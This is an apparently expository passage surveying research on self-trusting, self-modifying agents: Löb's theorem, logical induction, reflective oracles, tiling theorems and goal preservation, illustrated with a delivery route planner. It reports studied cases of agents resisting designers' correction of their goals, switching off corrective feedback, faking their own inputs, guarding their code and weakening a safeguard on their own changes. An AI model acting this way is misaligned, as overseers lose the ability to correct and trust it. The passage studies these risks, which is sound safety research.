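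Limiting a reasoner's computing power doesn't by itself remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem still holds. Critch (2016) proved this version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if a limited search finds a proof that the other will. If there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, both find it and cooperate. The programs' proof system can establish this conditional, and the bounded theorem then supplies the proof that both cooperate. This result doesn't establish which rewrites a planner should accept.

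*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* places the missing trust outside the proof system. An agent that acts on its proofs must already believe that the system is sound, even though it cannot prove this, and the same belief covers proofs by other agents. This is right for a proof the agent already has, but the difficulty returns when the agent must use the belief to reason about what a successor will do in general. The belief then works as an additional axiom, so the agent is reasoning in a stronger system than the one it trusts. If the successor also relies on the belief in its own arguments, it too is using the stronger system, which the agent does not already believe to be sound.

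### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal language cannot define its own truth. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz took a different approach by replacing "true" with a probability. MIRI announced their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

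Their function P gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1, including sentences that mention P. It is *coherent*, which means that it treats logical truths as certain, gives contradictions probability 0, and satisfies P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). One would also like P to be right about itself. The natural requirement is that if P(A) lies between two fractions a and b, P is certain of this, and if it does not, P is certain of that. No coherent P can satisfy this in full. The authors keep the first half, with a and b themselves excluded:

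If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

To see how this handles a paradox, let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore probability 0 to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to G, which is also a contradiction. So P(G) is exactly 0.3. P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or in any smaller interval around 0.3, but not to the claim that P(G) is exactly 0.3.

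A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a P exists, but it gives no method for calculating P. The later paper *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that P must assign probability 0 to the claim that it is both coherent and satisfies a version of the self-knowledge rule. P can therefore have both properties while assigning probability 1 to the claim that it lacks at least one of them.

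*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent P that satisfies the rule puts all its probability on nonstandard models, which contain numbers larger than every ordinary number. The sentence G gives an idea of why. P assigns probability 0.3 to P(G) being below 0.3, but probability 1 to the gap between P(G) and 0.3 being smaller than one hundredth, one thousandth, and so on. Dividing 1 by a nonzero gap that small gives a number larger than every ordinary number, which only a nonstandard model can contain.

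Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* develops an alternative in which some sentences have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In an extreme case, the range runs from 0 to 1. This avoids forcing a number onto a paradoxical sentence, but an agent that needs an expected utility may have no single figure to use. None of this work turns P into a working decision-maker. Fallenstein and Soares noted that the version with definite probabilities runs into the procrastination paradox.

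### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor described an algorithm for forming such beliefs in *Logical Induction* (2016). A standard argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can get anyone who breaks them to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. It is unclear what that means for mathematical questions, since a bookmaker may have done more of the calculation. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker can win easily.

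The algorithm simulates a market. A contract on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. Each day a separate program adds newly proved theorems, and the algorithm sets that day's prices.

1. It takes the first few programs from a list of all efficient traders, adding more each day. A trader counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
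2. It gives each trader a limited budget, blocks trades that could lose more than that, and combines all the traders into one large trader with suitable weights.
3. It searches for prices at which this large trader can make almost no profit that day, whichever way the undecided sentences turn out.

Such prices exist because each trader's orders have to change smoothly as prices change. If the large trader is buying a contract, the algorithm can raise the price until the trader stops buying or the price reaches $1, where buying cannot make a profit. If the trader is selling, the algorithm can lower the price. A fixed-point theorem shows that some set of prices works for all contracts at once. The algorithm allows the large trader a tiny profit each day, and these allowances shrink fast enough that their total is finite. So no trader on the list can make unlimited money while risking only a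 limited loss.

Many good properties follow from this one. Suppose an efficient program can list sentences of a certain kind, all of which turn out to be true. If the market kept pricing these sentences at 60 cents, a trader could keep buying them and grow rich. So the prices must rise towards $1, possibly long before anyone proves the individual sentences.

The self-trust property comes about in the same way. Roughly, if the algorithm estimates today how likely a sentence is, given that it will assign that sentence a probability above 0.9 on a specified later day, its estimate is at least about 0.9. If today's price were lower than that, a trader could buy now and sell on the later day at a profit. The error shrinks to zero over time. The algorithm therefore comes to rely on its later beliefs without being able to predict them, which is close to what Vingean reflection requires.

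This is weaker than trust in a proof system. If the theorem-proving program cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent, the algorithm never becomes certain of it, even in the limit. The self-trust theorem also gives no day by which the error becomes small, and on early days the prices can be almost anything.

The running time is an even bigger problem. The algorithm always finishes each day's calculation, but it finds the prices by brute-force search. With 40 sentences and 100 possible prices for each, there are 10⁸⁰ price lists to consider. Each additional sentence multiplies that number by 100, and the number of sentences grows from day to day. Logical induction proves that computable self-trust is possible, but nobody could run it on problems of realistic size.

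### An oracle that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) addresses a related problem. An agent cannot reason about an equally complex agent by simply simulating it, because the other agent may be simulating the first. The paper's agents can instead consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle.

A question to the oracle consists of a program and a number p: is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p? The program may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. If the probability is greater than p, the oracle must answer yes. If it is less, the oracle must answer no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds it needs. (For simplicity, this assumes a program that always outputs 0 or 1. The full definition also covers programs that may run for ever.)

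A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than p = ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle with fixed answers would always be wrong about this program. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below ½, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, so q would have to be 1.
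- If q is above ½, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, so q would have to be 0.
- If q is exactly ½, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random, and q = ½ is allowed.

With another threshold p, the same calculation gives q = 1 − p. A fixed-point theorem shows that a single oracle can satisfy the rules for all programs.

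With such an oracle, an agent can compare the expected utility of two actions even if the outcome depends on other agents that use the oracle too. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that agents who choose this way play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. In a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player chooses heads half the time.

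No program can compute all the answers of such an oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on suitable answers, but in general nobody can tell when they have settled. A game can also have several equilibria, and different oracles lead to different ones. The result is therefore mainly a consistent account of how agents could reason about their equals, though machine-learning researchers later made some use of it.

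### Agents that maximize expected utility

Planners that weigh probabilities and payoffs are closer to real software than planners that require proofs. Armstrong's *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (2013) examined what happens to Löb's theorem when "proved" is replaced with "very likely". The usual derivation fails, as the earlier example with 99% confidence showed. A commenter asked whether a different derivation might still work. Another replied that the probabilities of Christiano and colleagues, if they exist, must violate the probabilistic version of the theorem, so it cannot be proved in general.

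That removes an objection, but Armstrong did not show that an agent using probabilities will approve successors like itself. Demski and colleagues set out to show this in *Understanding Trust*, which they describe as a set of mathematical sketches. They define trust between decision-makers as follows: one trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. An agent tiles if it trusts its own later decisions in this sense.

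Even simple agents can fail the test. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin lands heads, though, the agent loses $10 by paying and gains nothing, so it refuses. Before the flip, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite its later self to pay.

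Demski and colleagues therefore study *updateless decision theory*, proposed by Wei Dai in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. It pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself.

The theory has two versions. In version 1.1 the agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning what it will do in every situation. The proof that this agent tiles takes a few lines and assumes only fairness, meaning that an agent's results depend on its behaviour and not on how it arrives at that behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good policy that produces the same behaviour without it. But the proof shows little about trust, because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and has no later decisions to trust. No powerful agent could choose its whole policy in advance.

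Version 1.0 chooses one action at a time without knowing what it will choose in other situations, which is more realistic but creates another problem. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent assigns probability q to its other choice being green, pressing green is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is below one third, even though pressing green twice would be better. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself into version 1.1.

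Version 1.0 tiles if one assumes that such coordination failures never happen. Demski and colleagues also prove this, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. In their main theorem, they try to derive this belief from how the agent makes decisions.

### The main theorem and its assumptions

Suppose the route planner has to decide on Monday how to load the vans and on Friday which road to take. On Monday it could also rewrite its code to force Friday's choice. Its estimates of how many parcels will arrive are as follows.

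| Monday's choice | Coast road on Friday | Motorway on Friday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load by district | 80 | 60 |
| Load by size | 70 | 50 |

Under the theorem's five assumptions, an agent using version 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one. In this example, the assumptions amount to the following.

- *Limited self-modification*: a rewrite fixes the planner's response to exactly one other situation, such as Friday's, and cannot force further rewrites.
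- *Fine-grained fairness*: a rewrite that forces the coast road is worth exactly as much as acting the same way outwardly on Monday and learning that the planner will take the coast road anyway.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure*: the planner knows that on Friday it will take whatever action then maximizes its expected utility, though it need not know which action that is.
- *Action coordination*: the road that is best when the planner considers Friday alone is also Friday's part of the best pair of choices.
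- *Faith in joint argmax*: the planner expects "whichever road belongs to the best pair" to turn out at least as well as the best pair it can name now. (The *argmax* is the action with the highest value.)

The proof compares the value of forcing a road with the value of leaving the choice until Friday. Fairness implies that a rewrite is worth at most the best entry in the table, which is 80. Faith in joint argmax implies that the planner expects at least 80 from loading the vans in the best way and taking whichever road belongs to the best pair. Action coordination and knowledge of the procedure imply that the planner will choose that road on Friday without a rewrite, so the rewrite gains nothing.

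This result comes much closer to Vingean reflection than the others, since the planner relies on a choice that it cannot predict. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about the argmax. If the planner suspected that Friday's calculation might contain mistakes, and so expected only 75 parcels from "whichever road I choose", forcing the coast road would look 5 parcels better, and the planner would have a reason to rewrite itself. The assumption rules out this kind of self-doubt. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation" of the Vingean principle.

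The restriction on rewrites is just as serious. The theorem covers only rewrites that change what the planner does in one situation, but replacing a search method changes what it does in thousands. The authors think they can relax this restriction considerably, but expect some limit to remain because an agent that learns from experience can never see all the consequences of a permanent change, and so cannot learn how good the change was. The theorem also rules out only a strict preference for rewriting, so an indifferent agent might still rewrite itself.

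The planner also has to estimate its own future estimates. The probabilities defined by Christiano and colleagues could represent these self-estimates without contradiction, but nobody can compute them. Logical induction can be computed in principle, but its early beliefs are nearly arbitrary. This is particularly bad for an updateless agent, because it acts on the commitments its earliest beliefs would recommend.

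Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want instead with a variation on the coin example, in which the coin may be biased and the agent sees some practice flips. If the predictor takes those flips into account when it considers what the agent would have done, the agent should too, and should pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor ignores the flips, so should the agent. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to. They suggest additional conditions on logical induction that might achieve this, including a modification by Sam Eisenstat that lets price changes count as ordinary learning from evidence. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would give a more realistic tiling theorem, "if still woefully unrealistic".

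### Replacing perfect foresight with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an informal and unreviewed extension written after September 2025, relaxes the assumption about the argmax. It first allows the agent's estimate of its future choice to fall short by ε. The other steps in the proof do not magnify this error, so the agent prefers rewriting itself by at most ε. In the delivery example, a shortfall of 5 parcels can make a rewrite look at most 5 parcels better.

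The next step is to have a learning agent face the same kind of decision repeatedly. It keeps estimates for each pair of actions and compares them with what it receives. Under certain conditions on its learning, the average shortfall over all rounds tends to zero, and so does the average preference for rewriting itself. The agent's own price system can supply the estimates, so the agent needs no separate belief that its later prices are reliable. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similarly limited notion in another setting, approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

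The extension still needs structural assumptions about the decision. One is that taking an action gives the agent no evidence about which action it takes in the other situation. For example, an agent might first choose between actions A and B. A yields 0.9 if the agent's other choice is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while B yields 0.8 or 0.1. A is better in either case. But if taking A is a sign that the other choice will be bad, and taking B is a sign that it will be good, the agent expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B.

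The extension offers two ways to drop this condition. In the first, the agent checks only that the action it actually takes is best against every possible choice in the other situation. It then tiles, but it may settle on an arrangement that is not the best available. In the second, the agent keeps experimenting, trying every pair of actions infinitely often but spending a shrinking share of its time on these trials. This works only if the situation recurs and each pair keeps the same average payoff. The agent need not try irreversible rewrites, since by fairness it can take the corresponding ordinary actions instead.

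An average that tends to zero is a weak guarantee for self-modification, though. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a harmful rewrite in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The average still tends to zero, but the agent has a reason to rewrite itself in the first round, and it may not be able to undo the change. The extension also still allows only one changed response per rewrite and assumes that the successor shares its predecessor's price system. It leaves open what happens when a successor forms its beliefs with its own learning system, which is the case the route planner faces when its candidate has a better way of thinking.

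The table sorts the repairs by what they concern and by whether they could run on a real machine.

| Repair | Belief, choice or persistence of a goal | Computable in practice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parametric polymorphism | Choice of successors, and persistence of a goal with a limited horizon | Only where the agent can find the proofs |
| Assertibility predicate | Belief, with a rule for choice | Only where the agent can find the proofs; endless chains need a nonstandard number |
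| Logics without introspection | Belief | No algorithm, and inconsistent with some self-referring sentences |
| Coherent self-referring probabilities | Belief | No, existence proof only |
| Logical induction | Belief | No, computable in principle but exponentially slow |
| Reflective oracles | Choice among agents that reason about each other | No, only approximations with no known stopping point |
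| Tiling with faith in joint argmax | Choice, and persistence of a goal as far as later choices serve it | No, assumes near-perfect estimates of future choices |
| Tiling with learned estimates | The same, but only on average over many rounds | No, relies on logical induction |

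## When a self-modifying agent keeps its goal

An agent could be certain that its successor reasons correctly and still give it a different goal. Whether it would depends mainly on how it scores its options, and researchers have studied this question without any theory of proofs.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Such a system chooses actions by their consequences, and it uses its current goal to judge any action that would change that goal.

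Suppose the route planner gets 90 of every 100 parcels to the right door, and it can switch to the goal of having every parcel scanned. The drivers already scan every parcel at the depot each morning, so the new goal would need hardly any computing, and the company would spend the saving on an extra van. Even with the van, only 60 parcels in 100 would reach the right door, because the planner would no longer be aiming for that. Switching would score 100 out of 100 by the new goal. But the planner still has the old goal when it chooses, and by that goal switching scores 60 and staying scores 90, so it keeps the old goal.

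This argument doesn't assume that the planner is attached to its goal. If the saving paid for enough vans that 95 parcels arrived, the planner would switch. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists three cases in which changing the goal can serve the current goal. An agent's goal might refer to its own stored utility function, for example by rewarding the time during which that function equals zero. The function might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. Or the agent might add a desire for retaliation and show it to rivals as a deterrent. If a rival firm stopped blocking the planner's vans for fear of retaliation, more parcels would arrive. Omohundro considers the first two cases unlikely.

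The argument holds only if the agent can predict how a change will affect its later behaviour and has a consistent goal to judge the change by. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to acquire consistent goals, because inconsistent ones waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles. It could end the waste by dropping any one of the three preferences, but each choice would leave it with a different goal. So becoming consistent may change an agent's goal before it has a settled one to protect.

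### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and any policy or utility function to use from the next step on. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and counts for γ times as much as the step before, where γ is a fixed number below 1. The most an agent can get in total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

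"Maximize expected utility" is ambiguous for such an agent, since its later versions may have another utility function and act differently. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three readings:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it changes.
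- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

The table applies these readings to the planner's choice, with one step per day and γ = 0.9. The totals start on the day after the choice. A constant daily score of 0.9 gives a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

| Agent | Value of staying | Value of switching | Result |
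| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10, since every parcel gets a scan | Switches |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9, since it expects to plan as before | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 9 | 6, since 60 in 100 parcels arrive | Stays |

For hedonistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that the best possible plan is to adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome. In their example, a program that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function by typing a command. Once it has made this change, it has no reason to play well and only has to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

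"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that, for ignorant agents, two policies have the same value if they differ only in a self-modification. Such an agent may therefore damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

The theorem about realistic agents supports Omohundro. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic reading, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are exactly as good by the original utility function. Suppose today's version acts optimally by the original goal and considers a successor that would do worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so installing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original policy, and an optimal agent will not install it. Tomorrow's version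 therefore also acts optimally, and the same argument applies to each later version.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent will keep its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, and their agent's changes to itself are still harmless however it breaks ties.

The theorem guarantees only performance as measured by the original goal, and only in situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so the stored goal itself can change. A planner that never uses the ferry could install a successor with absurd instructions for ferries. If a human dispatcher then overrode the successor and put a van on the ferry, the guarantee would not apply.

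The theorem also assumes that self-modifications have effects only through the agent's later behaviour. The fairness assumption of Demski and colleagues plays a similar role. Omohundro's three exceptions all violate the theorem's assumption. In one, the agent's goal is about its stored utility function, so it depends directly on the modification. In the other two, the modification itself frees memory or frightens a rival.

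The most important assumption here is that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows what each modification would lead to. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, never meets the Löbian obstacle, because its value function already gives the correct value of every successor. They grant that it is "nearly tautological" that such agents perform well. So their theorem identifies what an agent must compute to keep its goal, but not how a limited agent could estimate it, which a self-trust theorem would have to show.

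### The same goal with false evidence

Everitt and colleagues point out that their result would not stop the chess program from altering the board program so that it reports wins. The chess program's goal would stay the same, but its evidence of having achieved that goal would be false. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can increase the count without playing. He thinks a goal about what actually happens in the world avoids the problem.

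Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined this problem for four idealized agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Each has access to a "delusion box", which lets it change its own inputs as it likes. The agents want different things:

- A reinforcement-learning agent wants a high reward signal, and the box can supply one.
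- A goal-seeking agent wants inputs that show it has reached its goal, and the box can fake them.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its inputs correctly, which is easy if it makes them all the same.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants information it does not yet have. The box is no use to it, because it learns nothing from an input that it wrote itself.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as intended. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agents' code. Under reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to keep its code intact, because only a change to that code can take away the full reward the box guarantees.

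These agents can have stable goals and still do nothing useful. The result also doesn't help much in choosing a better goal, since a knowledge-seeking agent has no particular reason to do useful tasks such as delivering parcels.

### Small errors and distant losses

No real agent optimizes perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) replaces the perfect agent in Everitt and colleagues' model with an *ε-optimizer*, whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available. The rest of the model is unchanged, including the agent's unlimited ability to self-modify.

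They proved that by step t, such an agent's choices may be worth less than those of its original policy by as much as

ε/γ^(t − 1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

Because of discounting, a loss of δ on day t counts for only γ^(t − 1) × δ when seen from the first day. The agent tolerates a discounted loss of up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t − 1). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is one per cent of the maximum total of 10, this limit more than triples every eleven days.

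| Day | Largest possible loss of future value, out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.32 |
| 23 | 1.02 |
| 34 | 3.24 |
| 45 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues also show that the worst case can nearly happen. Suppose a perfect planner would get every parcel to the right door. A flawed planner instead installs a series of successors that work perfectly for 44 days and then leave all parcels at the depot forever. On day one, this plan is worth about 9.90 out of 10, which is within the planner's tolerance. From day 45, the plan loses all the remaining value. If the planner had kept its original way of deciding, it would have reassessed the plan that day and found the loss to be a hundred times its tolerance, but by then it has replaced the part of itself that would have done so.

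One initial tolerance is enough for the damage to grow, even if later versions make no new mistakes. Discounting removes the procrastination paradox, but here it gives little weight to a disaster far in the future.

Other kinds of imperfection do not grow in this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step, its loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, with or without self-modification. If instead its probabilities are off by at most 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. A wrong discount factor also causes a bounded loss. But if the agent also makes even a small optimization error, exponential growth becomes possible again.

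The result describes the worst case, with no humans to correct the agent, so typical agents may get worse more slowly. The rate also depends on the discount factor. If each day counts for 99% as much as the day before and the agent again tolerates a loss of 1% of the maximum, the loss can become total only after about 460 days. An agent that cares less about later days has lost almost nothing by its own standard. The loss is a problem for people who care about day 45 as much as day one and chose a discount factor only to make the calculation manageable.

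Tětek and colleagues describe the loss as growing misalignment, but they measure it as value lost according to the original goal. That measure doesn't distinguish a successor with a different goal from one that has the same goal but pursues it badly. Their theorem therefore limits the combined loss from changed goals and reduced capability, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Agents that change how they learn

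A self-modifying agent may also change how it learns. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that makes a change only if it has proved that the change immediately raises its utility. The paper shows that such an agent can lose the guarantee that it can learn, even if all its proofs are correct.

Their result depends on *capacity*, which they measure as the largest number of examples that a family of prediction rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. Suppose the planner uses a polynomial in the time of day to predict whether a customer is at home, and predicts "at home" whenever the polynomial is above zero. A polynomial of degree 1 can match any pattern in two records, and one of degree 30 can match any pattern in 31, even if the pattern is due to chance. If the planner raises the degree whenever this improves the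 fit to past records, every change looks like an improvement, but the planner needs more and more records to tell a real pattern from chance.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a guarantee that it can learn from any source of data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the rules it could ever reach, taken together. They call the conflict between immediate gains and this condition the *utility–learning tension*.

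Wang and colleagues also propose a safeguard, the Two-Gate rule. It accepts a change only if the new version beats the old one by a set margin on separate test data and stays within a family of rules with limited capacity. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a fixed amount τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best possible error within the family is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the Two-Gate rule accepts at most ten changes. But the agent might find it useful to weaken the Two-Gate rule itself. Wang and colleagues say that somebody must protect it from outside, make it unchangeable or ensure that every change to it preserves the same limit, but they don't claim to have solved this problem.

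These theorems don't imply that the agent's goal changes. They bear on goals indirectly, when people teach an agent its goal by correcting it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that safety training is a signal the agent has to learn from, so an agent that has made itself unable to learn no longer responds to correction. Suppose the company marks twenty deliveries as wrong because the driver left the parcel with a neighbour. A planner with very large capacity could memorize the twenty addresses and keep using neighbours everywhere else.

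This danger is plausible, but the theorem gives it only limited support. An agent that loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data may still learn from the data it actually gets. The theorem also assumes independent examples from a fixed source, whereas people who correct an agent react to what it has just done. Finally, Wang and colleagues' proof that an agent will drive itself past the limit assumes a utility function that directly rewards extra capacity.

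### No perfect test for successors

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a given property will persist through unrestricted self-modification. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in general. For any program M, one can write a self-modifying program that loses the property if M stops and keeps it otherwise. An algorithm that could always decide whether the property persists could therefore also decide whether M stops.

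*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves a related result about gates, programs that accept or reject each proposed change to an agent. No gate that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and reject everything else, even if the objective is perfectly specified, because the changed agent may contain a copy of the gate. Such an agent could run the gate on its own code, then deliver more parcels than before if the gate rejects it and none if the gate accepts it, so either answer would be wrong.

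A gate can still be safe if it is allowed to reject some good changes, as a fixed proof checker is. These results therefore rule out only a perfect gate, and they don't establish how many useful changes a safe gate would reject. For AI systems built on language models, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats goal preservation over long series of updates as an open question. Some designs therefore monitor the goal as the system changes, as *SAHOO* (2026) does with an index of goal drift.

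### Which causes of goal change self-trust addresses

A self-trust theorem helps only if the agent makes the decision and its uncertainty about the successor's reasoning is what stands in the way.

| What goes wrong | Would a self-trust theorem help? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent cannot tell whether a successor with the same goal will pursue it well | Yes, this is the case such theorems are for |
| The agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have then | No, it has to score the future by its present goal |
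| The agent overlooks that an action will change its own code | No, it needs a better model of itself |
| The agent accepts a small discounted loss that later becomes large | Only if the theorem limits the loss at every later step |
| The designers represented the goal wrongly at the start | No, each successor inherits the mistake |
| A learning error changes the goal | Only if the agent evaluates the new version before it takes over |
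| Somebody else rewrites the agent's goal | No, the agent never approves the change |

Learning errors are easy to mistake for failures of self-modification. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent that improves its estimates through ordinary learning does not modify itself, because it follows the same overall policy throughout. If engineers change a system's goal through training, the system hasn't chosen a successor, so a theorem about its choices does not apply. The theorem might become relevant if the system could inspect the result and refuse it.

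Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes itself, so outside tampering needs a different model. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe agents that the environment runs and can modify. Access controls and backups would protect the route planner against a hacker more directly than any theorem about successors.

Some outside changes are repairs, however. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its first utility function. It may also modify itself to stop learning. Suppose the planner currently values only speed, and its designers have arranged for customer feedback to rewrite its utility function. If it foresees that the feedback will make it value quiet evening deliveries as well, it will expect its deliveries to become slower. Its current goal then gives it a reason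 to switch the feedback off. The designers could instead give it the fixed goal of serving customers as they would like, and have it treat feedback as evidence of their preferences. The planner could then change its mind about evening deliveries without changing its goal.

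## The case that the results mainly serve stable goals

An agent that judges the future by its present goal still has to work out whether a successor will pursue that goal well. MIRI's main argument for studying self-trust is that builders who want a goal to last need far more reliable self-modification than builders who only want a more capable system. Yudkowsky set this out in May 2013 in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*. The argument comes down to these premises:

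1. Self-improvement can begin with crude methods, such as genetic algorithms, that don't preserve any goal.
2. Keeping the same goal through a very large number of changes demands a higher standard of self-modification.
3. Mathematical work on self-trust helps builders meet that standard.

If these claims all hold, the work helps careful builders, but a careless one could build AI without it. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* stated this conclusion bluntly: "Nobody said you needed to solve the Lob problem to build an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as versatile as a person). Critics mostly accept that self-improvement can start crudely, but they dispute how high the standard has to be and whether this kind of mathematics helps anyone reach it.

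### A crude start

A genetic algorithm makes many random variations of a program, keeps those that score best on a test, and repeats the process with those. Suppose the delivery company improves its route planner this way and measures success by the drivers' scans. A variant that gets drivers to scan parcels early may score higher than one that gets more parcels to the right door. After a few thousand rounds, the planner may be very good at collecting scans and no longer aim at deliveries.

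In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant expected the fastest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, very different from a system designed with safety in mind. Developers have since built programs that improve their own code by evolutionary trial and error. This supports the premise that crude methods can start self-improvement, but not that they can take it very far.

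Yudkowsky also concedes that an AI clever enough to modify itself cleanly will tend to do so anyway, for the reasons Omohundro gave. The mathematics is therefore most useful for the period after a system can improve itself and before it can reliably protect its goal. The danger is that the goal changes during this period. If the planner has come to value scans by the time it learns to protect its goal, it will protect the goal of collecting scans.

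An AI might also refuse to improve itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves will have reason to fear more capable successors, much as people do, and will therefore probably hold back. But Salib grants that some such systems could lack the abilities needed to recognize the risk, and these are the crude systems that worry Yudkowsky. A genetic algorithm also doesn't need the program's consent, so a company could keep improving a planner that would have preferred to stay as it was.

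Yudkowsky concludes that a careful project needs some advantage over its rivals, because otherwise a less careful one may finish first with a sloppier system. Results on self-trust would reduce the careful project's handicap by letting it accept improvements it would otherwise reject. The immediate benefit is speed, but only builders who insist on a stable goal need this help.

### How reliable each change has to be

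Yudkowsky wants a goal to survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". Suppose each change independently has a chance p of corrupting the goal. The goal then survives n changes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For this probability to be at least 99%, p can be at most about 0.01/n.

| Number of changes | Highest error rate per change for a 99% chance of survival | Chance of survival if each change has a one-in-a-million error rate |
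| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.999% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 37% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | Practically zero |

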